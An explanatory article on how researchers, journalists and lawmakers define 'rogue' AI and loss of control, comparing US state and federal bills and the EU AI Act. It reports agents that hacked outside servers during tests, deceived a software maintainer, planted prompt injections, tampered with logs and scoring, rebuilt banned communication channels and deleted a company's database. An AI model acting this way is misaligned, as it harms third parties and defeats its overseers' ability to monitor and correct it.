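# Rogue AI models: what the term covers and how regulators could define and detect them

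## What people mean by a "rogue" AI model

Politicians, regulators and journalists call an AI model "rogue" when it acts against the people running it, or against the public, without being told to. Researchers were using the word by 2023. American lawmakers took it up in the summer of 2026, after an OpenAI model broke into another company's systems during a test. On 23 July Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and called for the federal government to have clear authority "to shut down rogue AI models". Lieu's office wrote in the announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), that the OpenAI model "recently went rogue".

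The announcement doesn't define the word, and Lieu's use of it is ambiguous. He said powerful systems "can go rogue, behave in extremely dangerous ways, or even resist human intervention". If he was listing separate dangers, a model can go rogue without endangering or resisting anyone. If he was describing one danger in increasingly strong terms, resisting human control is part of what "rogue" means. A regulator deciding whether an event counts as rogue could reach different answers under the two readings.

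A *model* is a trained program, a file of numbers called weights, and its *developer* is the company that trains it. A model alone only turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. It becomes an *agent* when someone connects it to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and lets it take many steps towards a task by itself. Nearly everything people now call rogue behaviour comes from agents. The *operator* is whoever runs the model, which may be the developer, a customer or a body that tests models. *Frontier models* are the most capable ones of their time. Testers usually run agents inside a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting anything outside, although an operator may deliberately leave a route to the internet open.

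*Misalignment* is a tendency, so people can only infer it from behaviour. A model is misaligned when it tends to pursue ends, or use means, that its developer and operator did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that governments initiated at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, describes two ways this happens, with examples that involve no hostility. A developer may set a goal that doesn't match what the developer wants. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but did not make the systems more accurate. Or the model may learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

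### A capability, a tendency, an act or a condition

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, formally defined a "potentially rogue AI" as any system acting by itself that "could behave in ways that would be catastrophically harmful" to much of humanity. The definition covers systems that could cause such harm, whether or not they ever do. Bengio starts from the premise that brains are biological machines and infers that a machine could have human-level intelligence. A computer that learned as well as a human would then outdo people, because it could copy itself, pool what the copies learned and read most of the internet. Engineers already know how to train systems to pursue goals. Someone could therefore build a superintelligent system that sets its own goals, and it would be potentially rogue unless those goals guaranteed human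 well-being.

Bengio gave the example of a machine that is told to fix climate change and designs a virus to reduce the human population. He answered the objection that what could happen need not happen by arguing that nobody yet knew how to align such a system well enough, and that the gap in power between machine and people would magnify even a slight misalignment. He also wrote that no AI this dangerous existed at the time. An official applying his definition would look for a dangerous capability combined with a lack of assurance about the system's goals. The definition could therefore cover a system with a spotless record and exclude one that had broken into a company's servers.

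"Loss of control" describes the situation people end up in. The Safety Report, which Bengio also chaired, uses the phrase for general-purpose AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". This would require a system that is able to undermine human control, is inclined to do so, and is deployed with the access and opportunity it needs. The report distinguishes this outcome from the unintended outputs of present-day systems. It considers only active loss of control, and leaves out the passive kind, in which people hand over so many decisions that they gradually lose their influence.

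The report's glossary uses a different wording, "no clear path to regaining control", which also appears in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The two wordings are similar, but a case can fit one and not the other. Suppose an operator spends two days with no idea how to stop an agent, then finds that revoking one password does it. The operator had no clear path to regaining control for those two days, even though regaining it turned out to be easy.

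Other writers define loss of control much more narrowly or broadly. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) reads the Safety Report's definition as covering only catastrophic or existential cases, and bases its emergency response scheme on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines loss of control as the point when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. A system that is only erratic meets that definition, but the review covers only systems that seek power and resist correction. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that a search of the AI literature and other safety-critical industries failed to find a common and usable definition.

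*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the problem is more basic, because writers on loss of control often never settle what control is. The paper defines it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and points out that control always belongs to somebody, at some level. This correction is useful because a testing body can lose control of what an agent is doing while keeping full control of the machine it runs on, and the owner of a website the agent attacks may have no control over either.

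METR, a non-profit that assesses frontier models, uses a narrower definition in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report concerns the risk of a "rogue deployment", meaning "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". It considers the agents' means, motive and opportunity, which are what harmful things they could do, whether they might attempt them, and whether an attempt would get past the safeguards. METR judged that agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in early 2026, though not highly robust ones. A rogue deployment can therefore be small, harmless so far, and easy to switch off once somebody notices it. The definition doesn't specify which humans must know about the agents or permit them, so it is unclear whether it covers agents that an employee secretly runs for private purposes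 without the company's permission.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses the more neutral term "unsanctioned". Its *Incident Report* (August 2026) applies the term to distinct actions that agents took beyond the scope of a hacking test. AISI counted 19 of these in 10 of 122 runs, which was possible because the term refers to individual acts. To identify one, an investigator needs a record of what the agent did and a statement of what its operator allowed, but does not have to work out what the model tends to do in general or whether anyone could have stopped it.

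Reporters use "rogue" for all of these and for much milder behavior. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* covers AISI's findings together with disclosures by OpenAI and Meta. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, complained in the article that people were lumping different failures together. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of their containment, a mistake had connected earlier Anthropic and Meta tests to the internet, and AISI had opened the connection deliberately. *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) uses the word even more broadly. One of its examples is an agent that cancels a customer's phone plan after being asked to save money on it.

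AISI's incident, which headline writers called rogue, is classified differently under almost every one of these definitions. The agents' actions were unsanctioned, but there was no rogue deployment in METR's sense, because AISI had started the agents itself and knew they were running. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, so stopping the agents was far from "extremely costly or impossible". But AISI had not anticipated the extent and severity of the behaviour, so one could fairly call it a loss of control under the lower standard, the ability to predict and steer. The incident doesn't establish whether the models were "potentially rogue" in Bengio's sense, because an attempt to slip bad code into one software project is weak evidence for or against catastrophic capability.

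### Misuse, malfunction and hijacking

When a criminal uses a model to write malicious code, the criminal supplies the intent and the model complies. Bengio and colleagues class this as malicious use, and AISI likewise distinguishes deliberate misuse from cases in which capable agents take unintended action beyond their authorised scope. This distinction blurs when a person sets out to produce an uncontrolled system. Bengio considers the fastest route to a rogue AI to be a person with the skills and means building one in order to kill people. The Safety Report also allows that someone might instruct a system to undermine human control, and mentions other motives, such as an emotional attachment to an AI that makes a user want its restrictions removed.

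The definitions also disagree about cases like these. If "rogue" means a lasting condition in which nobody controls the system, it doesn't matter who started it. But an agent that attacks a hospital on its operator's orders is not rogue if the term means acting outside the operator's limits, so a rule based on that definition needs a separate rule about misuse.

Hacking tests create a milder version of the same ambiguity. The operator tells an agent to break into computers and switches off the filters that would normally stop it, but the agent then breaks into computers that its instructions didn't cover.

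Malfunction is harder to distinguish from rogue behaviour, because a broad definition of malfunction includes it. The Safety Report's glossary describes a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended, and the report lists loss of control under that heading, alongside plain unreliability. In practice, rogue behaviour differs from other malfunctions in how the failure unfolds. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) says that software has usually failed by freezing, crashing or getting stuck, whereas agents increasingly fail by continuing to act in ways nobody wanted. It cites an agent that got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's bookings. The agent did its job competently but harmed strangers, unlike a chatbot that malfunctions in the everyday sense by giving the wrong opening hours for the gym.

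Another of their cases is borderline. In April 2026, an agent doing a routine task at a company ran into a problem and, while trying to fix it, deleted the company's database and all the backups. Nobody could tell from the damage alone whether the agent had made a mistake or had overridden a limit it ran into, though the record of its steps might show which.

A *hijacked* agent is one that follows an outsider's instructions. The usual method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text in a web page, a file or a bug report so that an AI tool reading it treats the text as a command. The tool then works against its own operator. To the operator this looks very much like going rogue, but it happens because the tool obeys text it should not, and the attacker who wrote that text has usually been human. The attacker can also be another agent. AISI found that one of its agents had tried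 to plant hidden instructions of this kind for other people's AI coding tools to pick up. Had a tool obeyed, an agent would have hijacked it with no human attacker involved. AISI also found that one agent had left accounts and instructions behind, and that later agents working on the same challenge discovered and used them. Under the existing categories, it is unclear whether those later agents were hijacked, recruited or simply using what they found.

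A victim can see none of this at first. Schneier and Raghavan note that the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, looked like the work of a sophisticated criminal group. Only the operator's records could show that no criminal was involved.

### The quarrel over the word

Many people who study or report on AI would like to drop "rogue" altogether. *‘Going rogue’*, a column by Ahmed (2026) for Fortune, lists it with "escape" and "hallucinate" as words that make software sound like a person. Ahmed argues that such words suit the companies, because a public that believes agents act on their own account is less likely to notice human responsibility for building them. He quotes Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, who says such language makes control "much harder than it already is". Seth told the BBC that the agents in the Anthropic case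 were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Ahmed also borrows the phrase "accountability laundering" from Kate Crawford, who studies AI at the University of Southern California. At a trade show earlier in the year, she had described a shell game in which designer, deployer, business client and end user can each shift responsibility to another.

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute made the same complaint more bluntly. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American, adding that calling this "going rogue" risks hiding the human decisions that made it possible. By the autumn, newsroom guidance included the same objection. In the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, Anika Collier Navaroli quoted an Associated Press warning that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand", and compared the agents to a young relative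 of hers who had worked out a hotel's Wi-Fi password. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) recommend describing what people build a system to do and treating its users, never the system, as the ones who act, though they admit that the results can be clunky.

One complaint about the word "rogue" is that it shifts blame from people to the model. The worry is real, but the record of 2026 does not show that the word has misled officials. Lieu used it while proposing new duties for developers. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) reported that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, used it in September while warning AI companies that accountability lies with the humans who operate the tools. The gaps in liability that do exist have more to do with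 how legislators wrote older statutes. A different word would not close the gap that Zweifel-Keegan describes in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, which argues that consumer protection law covers what a company's agents do, while criminal hacking law may not reach as far.

The other complaint is that "rogue" misdescribes the events. The security writer Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan call them "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish as worded rather than as meant. OpenAI asked its model for a high score on a hacking test, and the model sought the answers on somebody else's servers. Schneier and Raghavan point out that no filter for malicious instructions would have caught this, because the instruction wasn't malicious. They propose a measure, the "Genie coefficient", of how far an agent's actions drift from what the person meant.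 They observe that many benchmarks score whether agents finish tasks, but none scores this drift.

The term is useful because it describes what went wrong without attributing malice to the software, and it acknowledges the role of the person who made the request. It also closely fits part of AISI's evidence. AISI published the prompt its agents had received, and after reading it, Schneier concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. AISI concedes that nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone.

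The genie comparison has trouble explaining deception. One of AISI's agents invented several identities and used them to press the volunteer maintainer of a piece of public software to accept malicious code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI wrote that the agent "was never instructed to deceive". Schneier could reply that the deceit was just another means to the end that nobody had forbidden, and AISI gives a similar explanation, calling the deception a by-product of pursuing the task. But in some of these runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the problem the intended way, so a badly worded wish cannot fully explain its behavior.

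The OpenAI case fits the genie account even less well, because the agents tried to deceive their operator, which the gods in the Midas story did not do. Greenblatt (2026), summarising an investigation by METR and the research group Redwood Research, reported that agents spent days trying to trick OpenAI's scoring program into accepting cheats and tried to tamper with logs.

"Fault" and "bug" are worse terms for a rogue model than "genie", because engineers expect a bug to stay where it is until someone repairs it. According to METR (2026), roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which the company meant to keep isolated from one another, had found a way to exchange messages. OpenAI deleted their message board, but the agents rebuilt it by another method and resumed sharing exploits, the company's researchers told a security conference in August. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research studies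 deceptive behaviour in AI, argues that such conduct has appeared at several developers, which is evidence that it isn't a quirk of one firm's training. Developers have strong commercial reasons to remove it, he told Scientific American, "and they still can't do it". Hobbhahn's business is built on this problem, but his point about incentives still holds.

None of that requires anyone to believe that software has a mind. Bengio and colleagues define deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and they state that their definitions assume nothing about consciousness. An investigator can therefore report that an agent deceived a volunteer, just as a biologist can report that an orchid deceives a wasp. Seth's own position allows for this, since his objection was to the storytelling. Hurley (2026), in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, recounts that Seth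 called a popular retelling of the OpenAI incident, full of rising and falling "AI civilizations", "dangerously misleading", but granted in the same post that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things". It remains uncertain what the agents' records implied about their surroundings. AISI could not establish when, if ever, its agent was treating the exercise as real and when as fiction, and it was describing a handful of events under unusually permissive conditions.

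AISI's word, "unsanctioned", is less open to these objections than the other terms. It implies no motive and covers deceit as well as clumsiness. But it shares the weakness Schneier found in the prompt, because it depends on limits that somebody set. AISI had not written down a ban on deceiving strangers because it had not thought one necessary. Anyone writing the term into law has to decide whether an agent can overstep a limit that its operator never stated.

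## How laws and bills define the behaviour

Legislators use the word "rogue" mostly in speeches. California's and New York's laws on frontier AI and the European Union's AI Act do not define it. These laws and the main bills in Congress use terms such as "loss of control", "critical safety incident" and "scheming behavior", whose meanings overlap but differ. Some of the definitions apply only after a death or an injury, while others apply as soon as a model deceives its developer, breaks a rule or pursues a goal nobody gave it, whether or not harm follows.

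Representatives Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, have proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for tracking AI agents, verifying who built and runs them, and withdrawing their access, according to Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. Gottheimer complained that agents were "running loose in our networks" and that nobody could verify who had built them. His complaint suggests that the sponsors mainly worry about agents of unknown origin, which is a different problem from a known operator failing to keep an agent within its limits.

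An earlier federal definition was based on what a model could do, regardless of what it had done. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 defined "dual-use foundation models" as large general-purpose models that were good, or could easily become good, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health and safety. Two of the order's three examples of such tasks were kinds of misuse, namely helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and enabling powerful cyberattacks. The third was "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" by deception or obfuscation. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

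Companies had to tell the government when they trained such models. The order set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations, the number of calculations used in training. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but the 10^26 figure reappears in California's law and in two federal bills. An official applying the order would have had to judge whether a model was capable of evasion before any evasion took place, whereas most later drafters have defined events.

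### State law in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a client note from the law firm Goodwin, describes it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, whether or not the model is on sale.

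The law's central term is "critical safety incident". The wording, which CounselStack, an online library of statutes, reproduces, has four clauses. Any one of these is enough:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or removes them, and this "results in death or bodily injury";
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm;
- there is a "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
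- a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

The deception clause covers only deception that happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The statute doesn't define loss of control. The injury requirement makes this less of a problem, because an official can start with an injury, even one as minor as a broken wrist, and trace its cause. But the requirement excludes every loss of control that damages only data, money or privacy, unless the damage is large enough to count as a catastrophe. Copying a file doesn't injure anyone, so the clause on weights can apply only if the copying leads to an injury later, for instance because a thief uses the model to attack a hospital. A model that copied its own weights to an outside server would not cause a critical safety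 incident by that act alone.

Only the deception clause can apply when nobody has suffered harm, and it requires the model to deceive its *developer*. Suppose a bank rents a model, runs it as an agent and finds that the agent has been falsifying the bank's logs. The clause doesn't obviously apply, because somebody else developed the model. The exemption for tests covers only evaluations designed to bring out deception, so the clause would still cover a model that unexpectedly deceives its developer during a test of, say, its programming skills, if the added risk were serious enough.

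"Catastrophic risk" is defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

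The comparison with a human criminal is meant to let officials avoid deciding whether software can commit a crime. It only partly succeeds, because murder and theft depend on intent, so an official would have to imagine both a human culprit and what that person meant to do. The definition also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not contribute materially. An agent is a model combined with other software, so a developer's lawyers would probably try this exclusion first.

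In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature states that models developed by smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be needed.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act ended up similar to California's law, but the version legislators passed in June 2025 included a clause close to the everyday meaning of "rogue". Under that clause, a frontier model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request, was a safety incident if the episode gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. Governor Kathy Hochul then reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes the compromise,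 in which negotiators replaced much of the text with the California law and kept several of New York's own provisions.

The amended Act uses California's term, "critical safety incident", and the clause on unrequested behaviour was probably removed with the older wording. The two states now define catastrophic risk identically, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, another law firm's comparison. New York also covers models in internal use, because a report must state whether the incident involved one. Hochul signed the amending bill on 27 March 2026, according to *New York S 8828* (2026), an entry in PolicyRisk's bill tracker. IRMI, an insurance trade publisher, reports that the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

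### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" purely by its results. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The system's goal doesn't matter, and there is no minimum number of victims. A chatbot whose medical advice led to a death would count, as would an agent that cut off a town's water while pursuing a goal nobody had given it. An agent that evaded its operator for a week without hurting anyone would not count unless it infringed someone's rights, perhaps by reading private messages.

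Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. This duty began on 2 August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the European Commission power to enforce it a year later. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

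The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show compliance with the Act. Signatories must assess four risks, one of which is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code lists possible sources of this risk, including misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed. Signatories therefore have to look for these tendencies before anyone is harmed, whereas the Act's definition depends on the consequences. The code reduces this difference in one respect by requiring signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model's removal of its own weights.

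China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee issued in September 2025, is guidance, not law. It lists loss of control as a risk of AI and describes systems that might acquire resources by themselves, copy themselves and compete with people for power. This is close to the catastrophe Bengio had in mind in 2023. The framework gives a company little help in deciding whether a specific incident on its servers was a loss of control.

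### Two federal bills that require no injury

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a US House of Representatives bill, borrows California's term "critical safety incident" and the four clauses that define it. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill makes the definition much broader, mainly by deleting a few words. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as an incident whether or not it leads to an injury. The full text of the clause on loss of control is "loss of control of such model", so it doesn't require an injury either.

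Like California's law, the bill does not define "loss of control", but unlike that law, it does not limit the phrase in any other way. Under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, an official would find hardly any incidents. If it were enough that a developer could no longer reliably predict or steer the model, the official might find them every week. The bill gives an Under Secretary of Commerce wide powers to write regulations, and defining this phrase would be among the more useful ways to use them.

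The bill's deception clause matches California's almost word for word, including the narrow exemption for evaluations designed to elicit deception. The bill also uses the same figures for catastrophic risk, but it adds cyber weapons to the kinds of weapon a model might help with and doesn't count falls in share prices as property damage.

The FRONTIER Act defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. The main duties fall on developers that, over the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A higher tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Developers must meet both thresholds, so one that had spent billions on a very capable model but had less than $50 million in revenue would be exempt from these duties. Covered developers would have to assess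 a model's risks before deciding whether to use it internally, so the Act clearly covers unreleased models.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, took a broader approach in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill numbered S. 2938. They introduced it on the day Newsom signed SB 53. Their definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" has seven alternatives. An AI system meets it if it:

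- acts contrary to its instructions or programming;
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators set;
- alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation;
- "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators";
- pursues goals different from the intended ones;
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms; or
- "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as ...".

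Only the last of these mentions harm. The clause on intended scope resolves the difficulty AISI had with its unwritten ban on deceiving strangers, because an agent can exceed what its operator intended without breaking any rule the operator stated. But the definition also covers many ordinary failures. A model that replies in French after a user has asked for English has acted contrary to its instructions, which is a loss-of-control scenario under the literal wording.

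S. 2938 covers deceit under a separate term, "scheming behavior", which means behaviour "to deceive human designers or operators", including by hiding "true capabilities and objectives" or trying to subvert oversight or shutdown. This would cover the bank in the earlier example, since the term includes operators as well as developers, but not deceiving a member of the public. Investigators would also find it hard to establish that a model hid its true objectives, because they can only infer those objectives, as they can only infer misalignment.

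Both terms fall under a broader one, "adverse AI incident", which also covers threats to critical infrastructure, the risk that an adversary will weaponise a system, and a significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets. An attempt at any of these counts even if it fails. California's law has no equivalent.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill uses this definition for a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which would measure how likely each advanced system is to produce an adverse incident. "Advanced" again means more than 10^26 operations. Developers could not deploy such a system without taking part, so the programme would cover models before release. The definition would be unworkable as the trigger for a duty to report, but a broad definition does less damage as a list of things to test for. An exemption for tests would make no sense here, because the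 department's testers would be trying to provoke the behaviour.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran's bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the US House of Representatives, is H.R. 9917. It would make companies keep the means to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a "covered incident". A mistaken finding could therefore switch off a product that millions of people use, so its wording has to bear more weight than a definition that only leads to paperwork. There are four kinds of covered incident:

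- "sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down" the system;
- conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario".

Harm matters only to the second. The clause on sabotage doesn't specify who does the sabotaging, so it would cover an employee blocking a shutdown order even if the model had done nothing unusual. The clause on unintended conduct refers to "a developer or operator", and the "or" may extend it to misuse. If a criminal runs a model to attack a power company, the criminal intends the result but the developer does not. On a literal reading, the clause covers the attack because the developer did not intend it.

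The concealment clause covers hiding something from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, such as a program that reads an agent's logs, but does not mention lying to a person. It also requires an official to say what counts as the "intention" of a piece of software. Concealment of an action would usually be easier to prove and would work just as well as a test.

H.R. 9917 defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which an AI system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill gives four examples: the system disobeys an instruction in a setting that involves critical infrastructure or is otherwise high-stakes, alters its operating rules or safety restrictions without authorisation, subverts a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or gains unauthorised access to its own weights.

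These examples resemble clauses in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, but each of those clauses is enough by itself to meet the definition. In H.R. 9917, the examples follow the words "including with respect to", and the main clause is about goals. Suppose an operator wants a high score on a test, and the agent disables a monitor to get one. The developer's lawyer could argue that the agent had exactly the goal it was given and merely chose a bad way to reach it. A regulator could answer that Congress would hardly have listed disabling monitors unless it wanted such cases to count.

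The regulator has the better argument about conduct on the list, because the lawyer's reading would make the examples almost redundant. The lawyer's position is much stronger for unlisted conduct, such as breaking into a stranger's server to finish an assigned task. A definition based on goals is poorly suited to covering the behaviour that Schneier and Raghavan compare to a genie's, because that behaviour consists of reaching a requested goal by unwanted means.

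The bill exempts all four kinds of incident when they happen in "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as testing that takes place in a controlled environment, simulates real-world conditions and uses adversarial methods to find a system's flaws. It doesn't define "other structured testing" or specify whether the exemption still applies if an agent leaves the controlled environment during a test. One could argue that the exemption ends at that moment because the testing is no longer controlled, or that it continues because everything the agent does is still part of a structured test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach that prompted the bill began inside such a test.

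The bill covers a system only if the computing power used to develop it cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. If those prices halve, a developer can use twice as much computing power before the bill applies. The bill applies only to a company that operates the system, or a product that incorporates it, and offers it to third parties through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must together have earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year.

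The bill would not cover an unreleased model, because the model is not offered to third parties. It may also not cover a new model, because of the revenue test. If "such technology" means the particular system, a model launched in March 2027 would have no 2026 revenue and would not be covered until January 2028 at the earliest, by which time its developer might have replaced it. This gap would not arise if the phrase means all of a company's large systems taken together. The bill probably also excludes a developer that only publishes its weights for others to download, since a download is not much like a hosted service.

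The Secretary could fix some of this by regulation. H.R. 9917 requires the department to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards, taking into account factors such as the burden on small businesses and how developers make their weights available. The other two bills give officials less discretion. Under the FRONTIER Act, they could raise the coverage thresholds but not lower them, and under S. 2938, Congress would have to approve a new definition of an advanced system. None of the three bills lets officials change the definition of the behaviour itself, so only Congress could change the structured-testing exemption in H.R. 9917.

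### The definitions compared

| Measure and status | What triggers it | Harm threshold | Are tests exempt? | Do unreleased models count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order (revoked January 2025) | Capability, including evasion by deception | None; a serious risk is enough | No | Yes |
| California SB 53 (in force); New York's RAISE Act (effective January 2027) follows much of it | Harm, or deception of the developer | Death or bodily injury for loss of control; more than 50 casualties or $1 billion for a catastrophe; none for deception | Only evaluations designed to elicit deception | Yes |
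| EU AI Act, "serious incident" (in force) | Harm | Death, or serious harm of several listed kinds | Yes, before a model reaches the market, except in real-world conditions | Generally no |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (bill) | Access to weights, loss of control, deception of the developer, or harm | None, except for a catastrophe | Only evaluations designed to elicit deception | Yes |
| S. 2938 (bill) | Goal, conduct or deception | None, except in the last of seven clauses | No | Yes |
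| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 (bill) | Goal, interference with shutdown, concealment, or unintended conduct that does harm | 10 deaths or $100 million, for unintended conduct only | Yes, all structured testing | No |

### The bills in Congress after the November elections

At the end of November 2026 the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, where it has been since the summer, but its prospects have improved. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and on 18 November House Democrats chose Lieu as caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post. He wants the bill passed in the "lame duck" session, before the newly elected members take their seats, and told Bloomberg Government that it is "a common sense idea that should be put into law", Broadband Breakfast reports. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January lapses, and its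 sponsors have to reintroduce it. That includes the FRONTIER Act and S. 2938, which the Senate sent to its Commerce Committee in September 2025. Trump has threatened to become "Mr. Veto" towards Democratic legislation, though Giella describes AI as one of the few areas with support in both parties.

A similar measure has already stalled in the Senate. On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States. Unanimous consent lets the Senate skip its usual procedure, but a single objection blocks it, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy would have let companies decide whether to use the switch,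 whereas Lieu and Moran would also give the government that power. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI, but Kennedy rejected it as a delaying tactic.

The failure of Kennedy's AI kill switch bill surprised few people. The day before, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Senate had three AI bills and no timetable for a vote on any of them. *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (Touchberry, 2026) called the bill's defeat Congress's latest failed attempt to advance AI legislation.

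Paul objected partly to the definitions, warning that an open-ended requirement could cover search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would "have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis". This objection is weaker against H.R. 9917, because a hospital that uses a large model to check prescriptions doesn't sell the model, and very few medical software companies earn $500 million a year from a system that cost $100 million to train. A search company might well meet both tests. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, has objected to the whole idea for a different reason. He told NBC News that AI systems don't yet "autonomously grab computers" and resist being shut down, and that he would prefer Congress to require monitoring.

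A dispute between Congress and the states could decide which of these definitions a developer has to use. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in several areas, including incident reporting. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that stops states from exceeding federal standards. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of changes that would preserve more protective state laws and override weaker ones, but Broadband Breakfast found at the end of the month that no bill text had followed. Under the outline, someone would have to decide whether California's definition of "critical safety incident" is more protective than the FRONTIER Act's. The federal definition would be stricter on loss of control, because only California's requires an injury.

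## What happened in the 2026 incidents, and who noticed

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and AISI each disclosed that agents had acted against real people or companies during tests. The known damage was modest, but some operators were very slow to notice the incidents. Anthropic learned of one intrusion about seven months after it happened, and only because staff were gathering records for an outside review.

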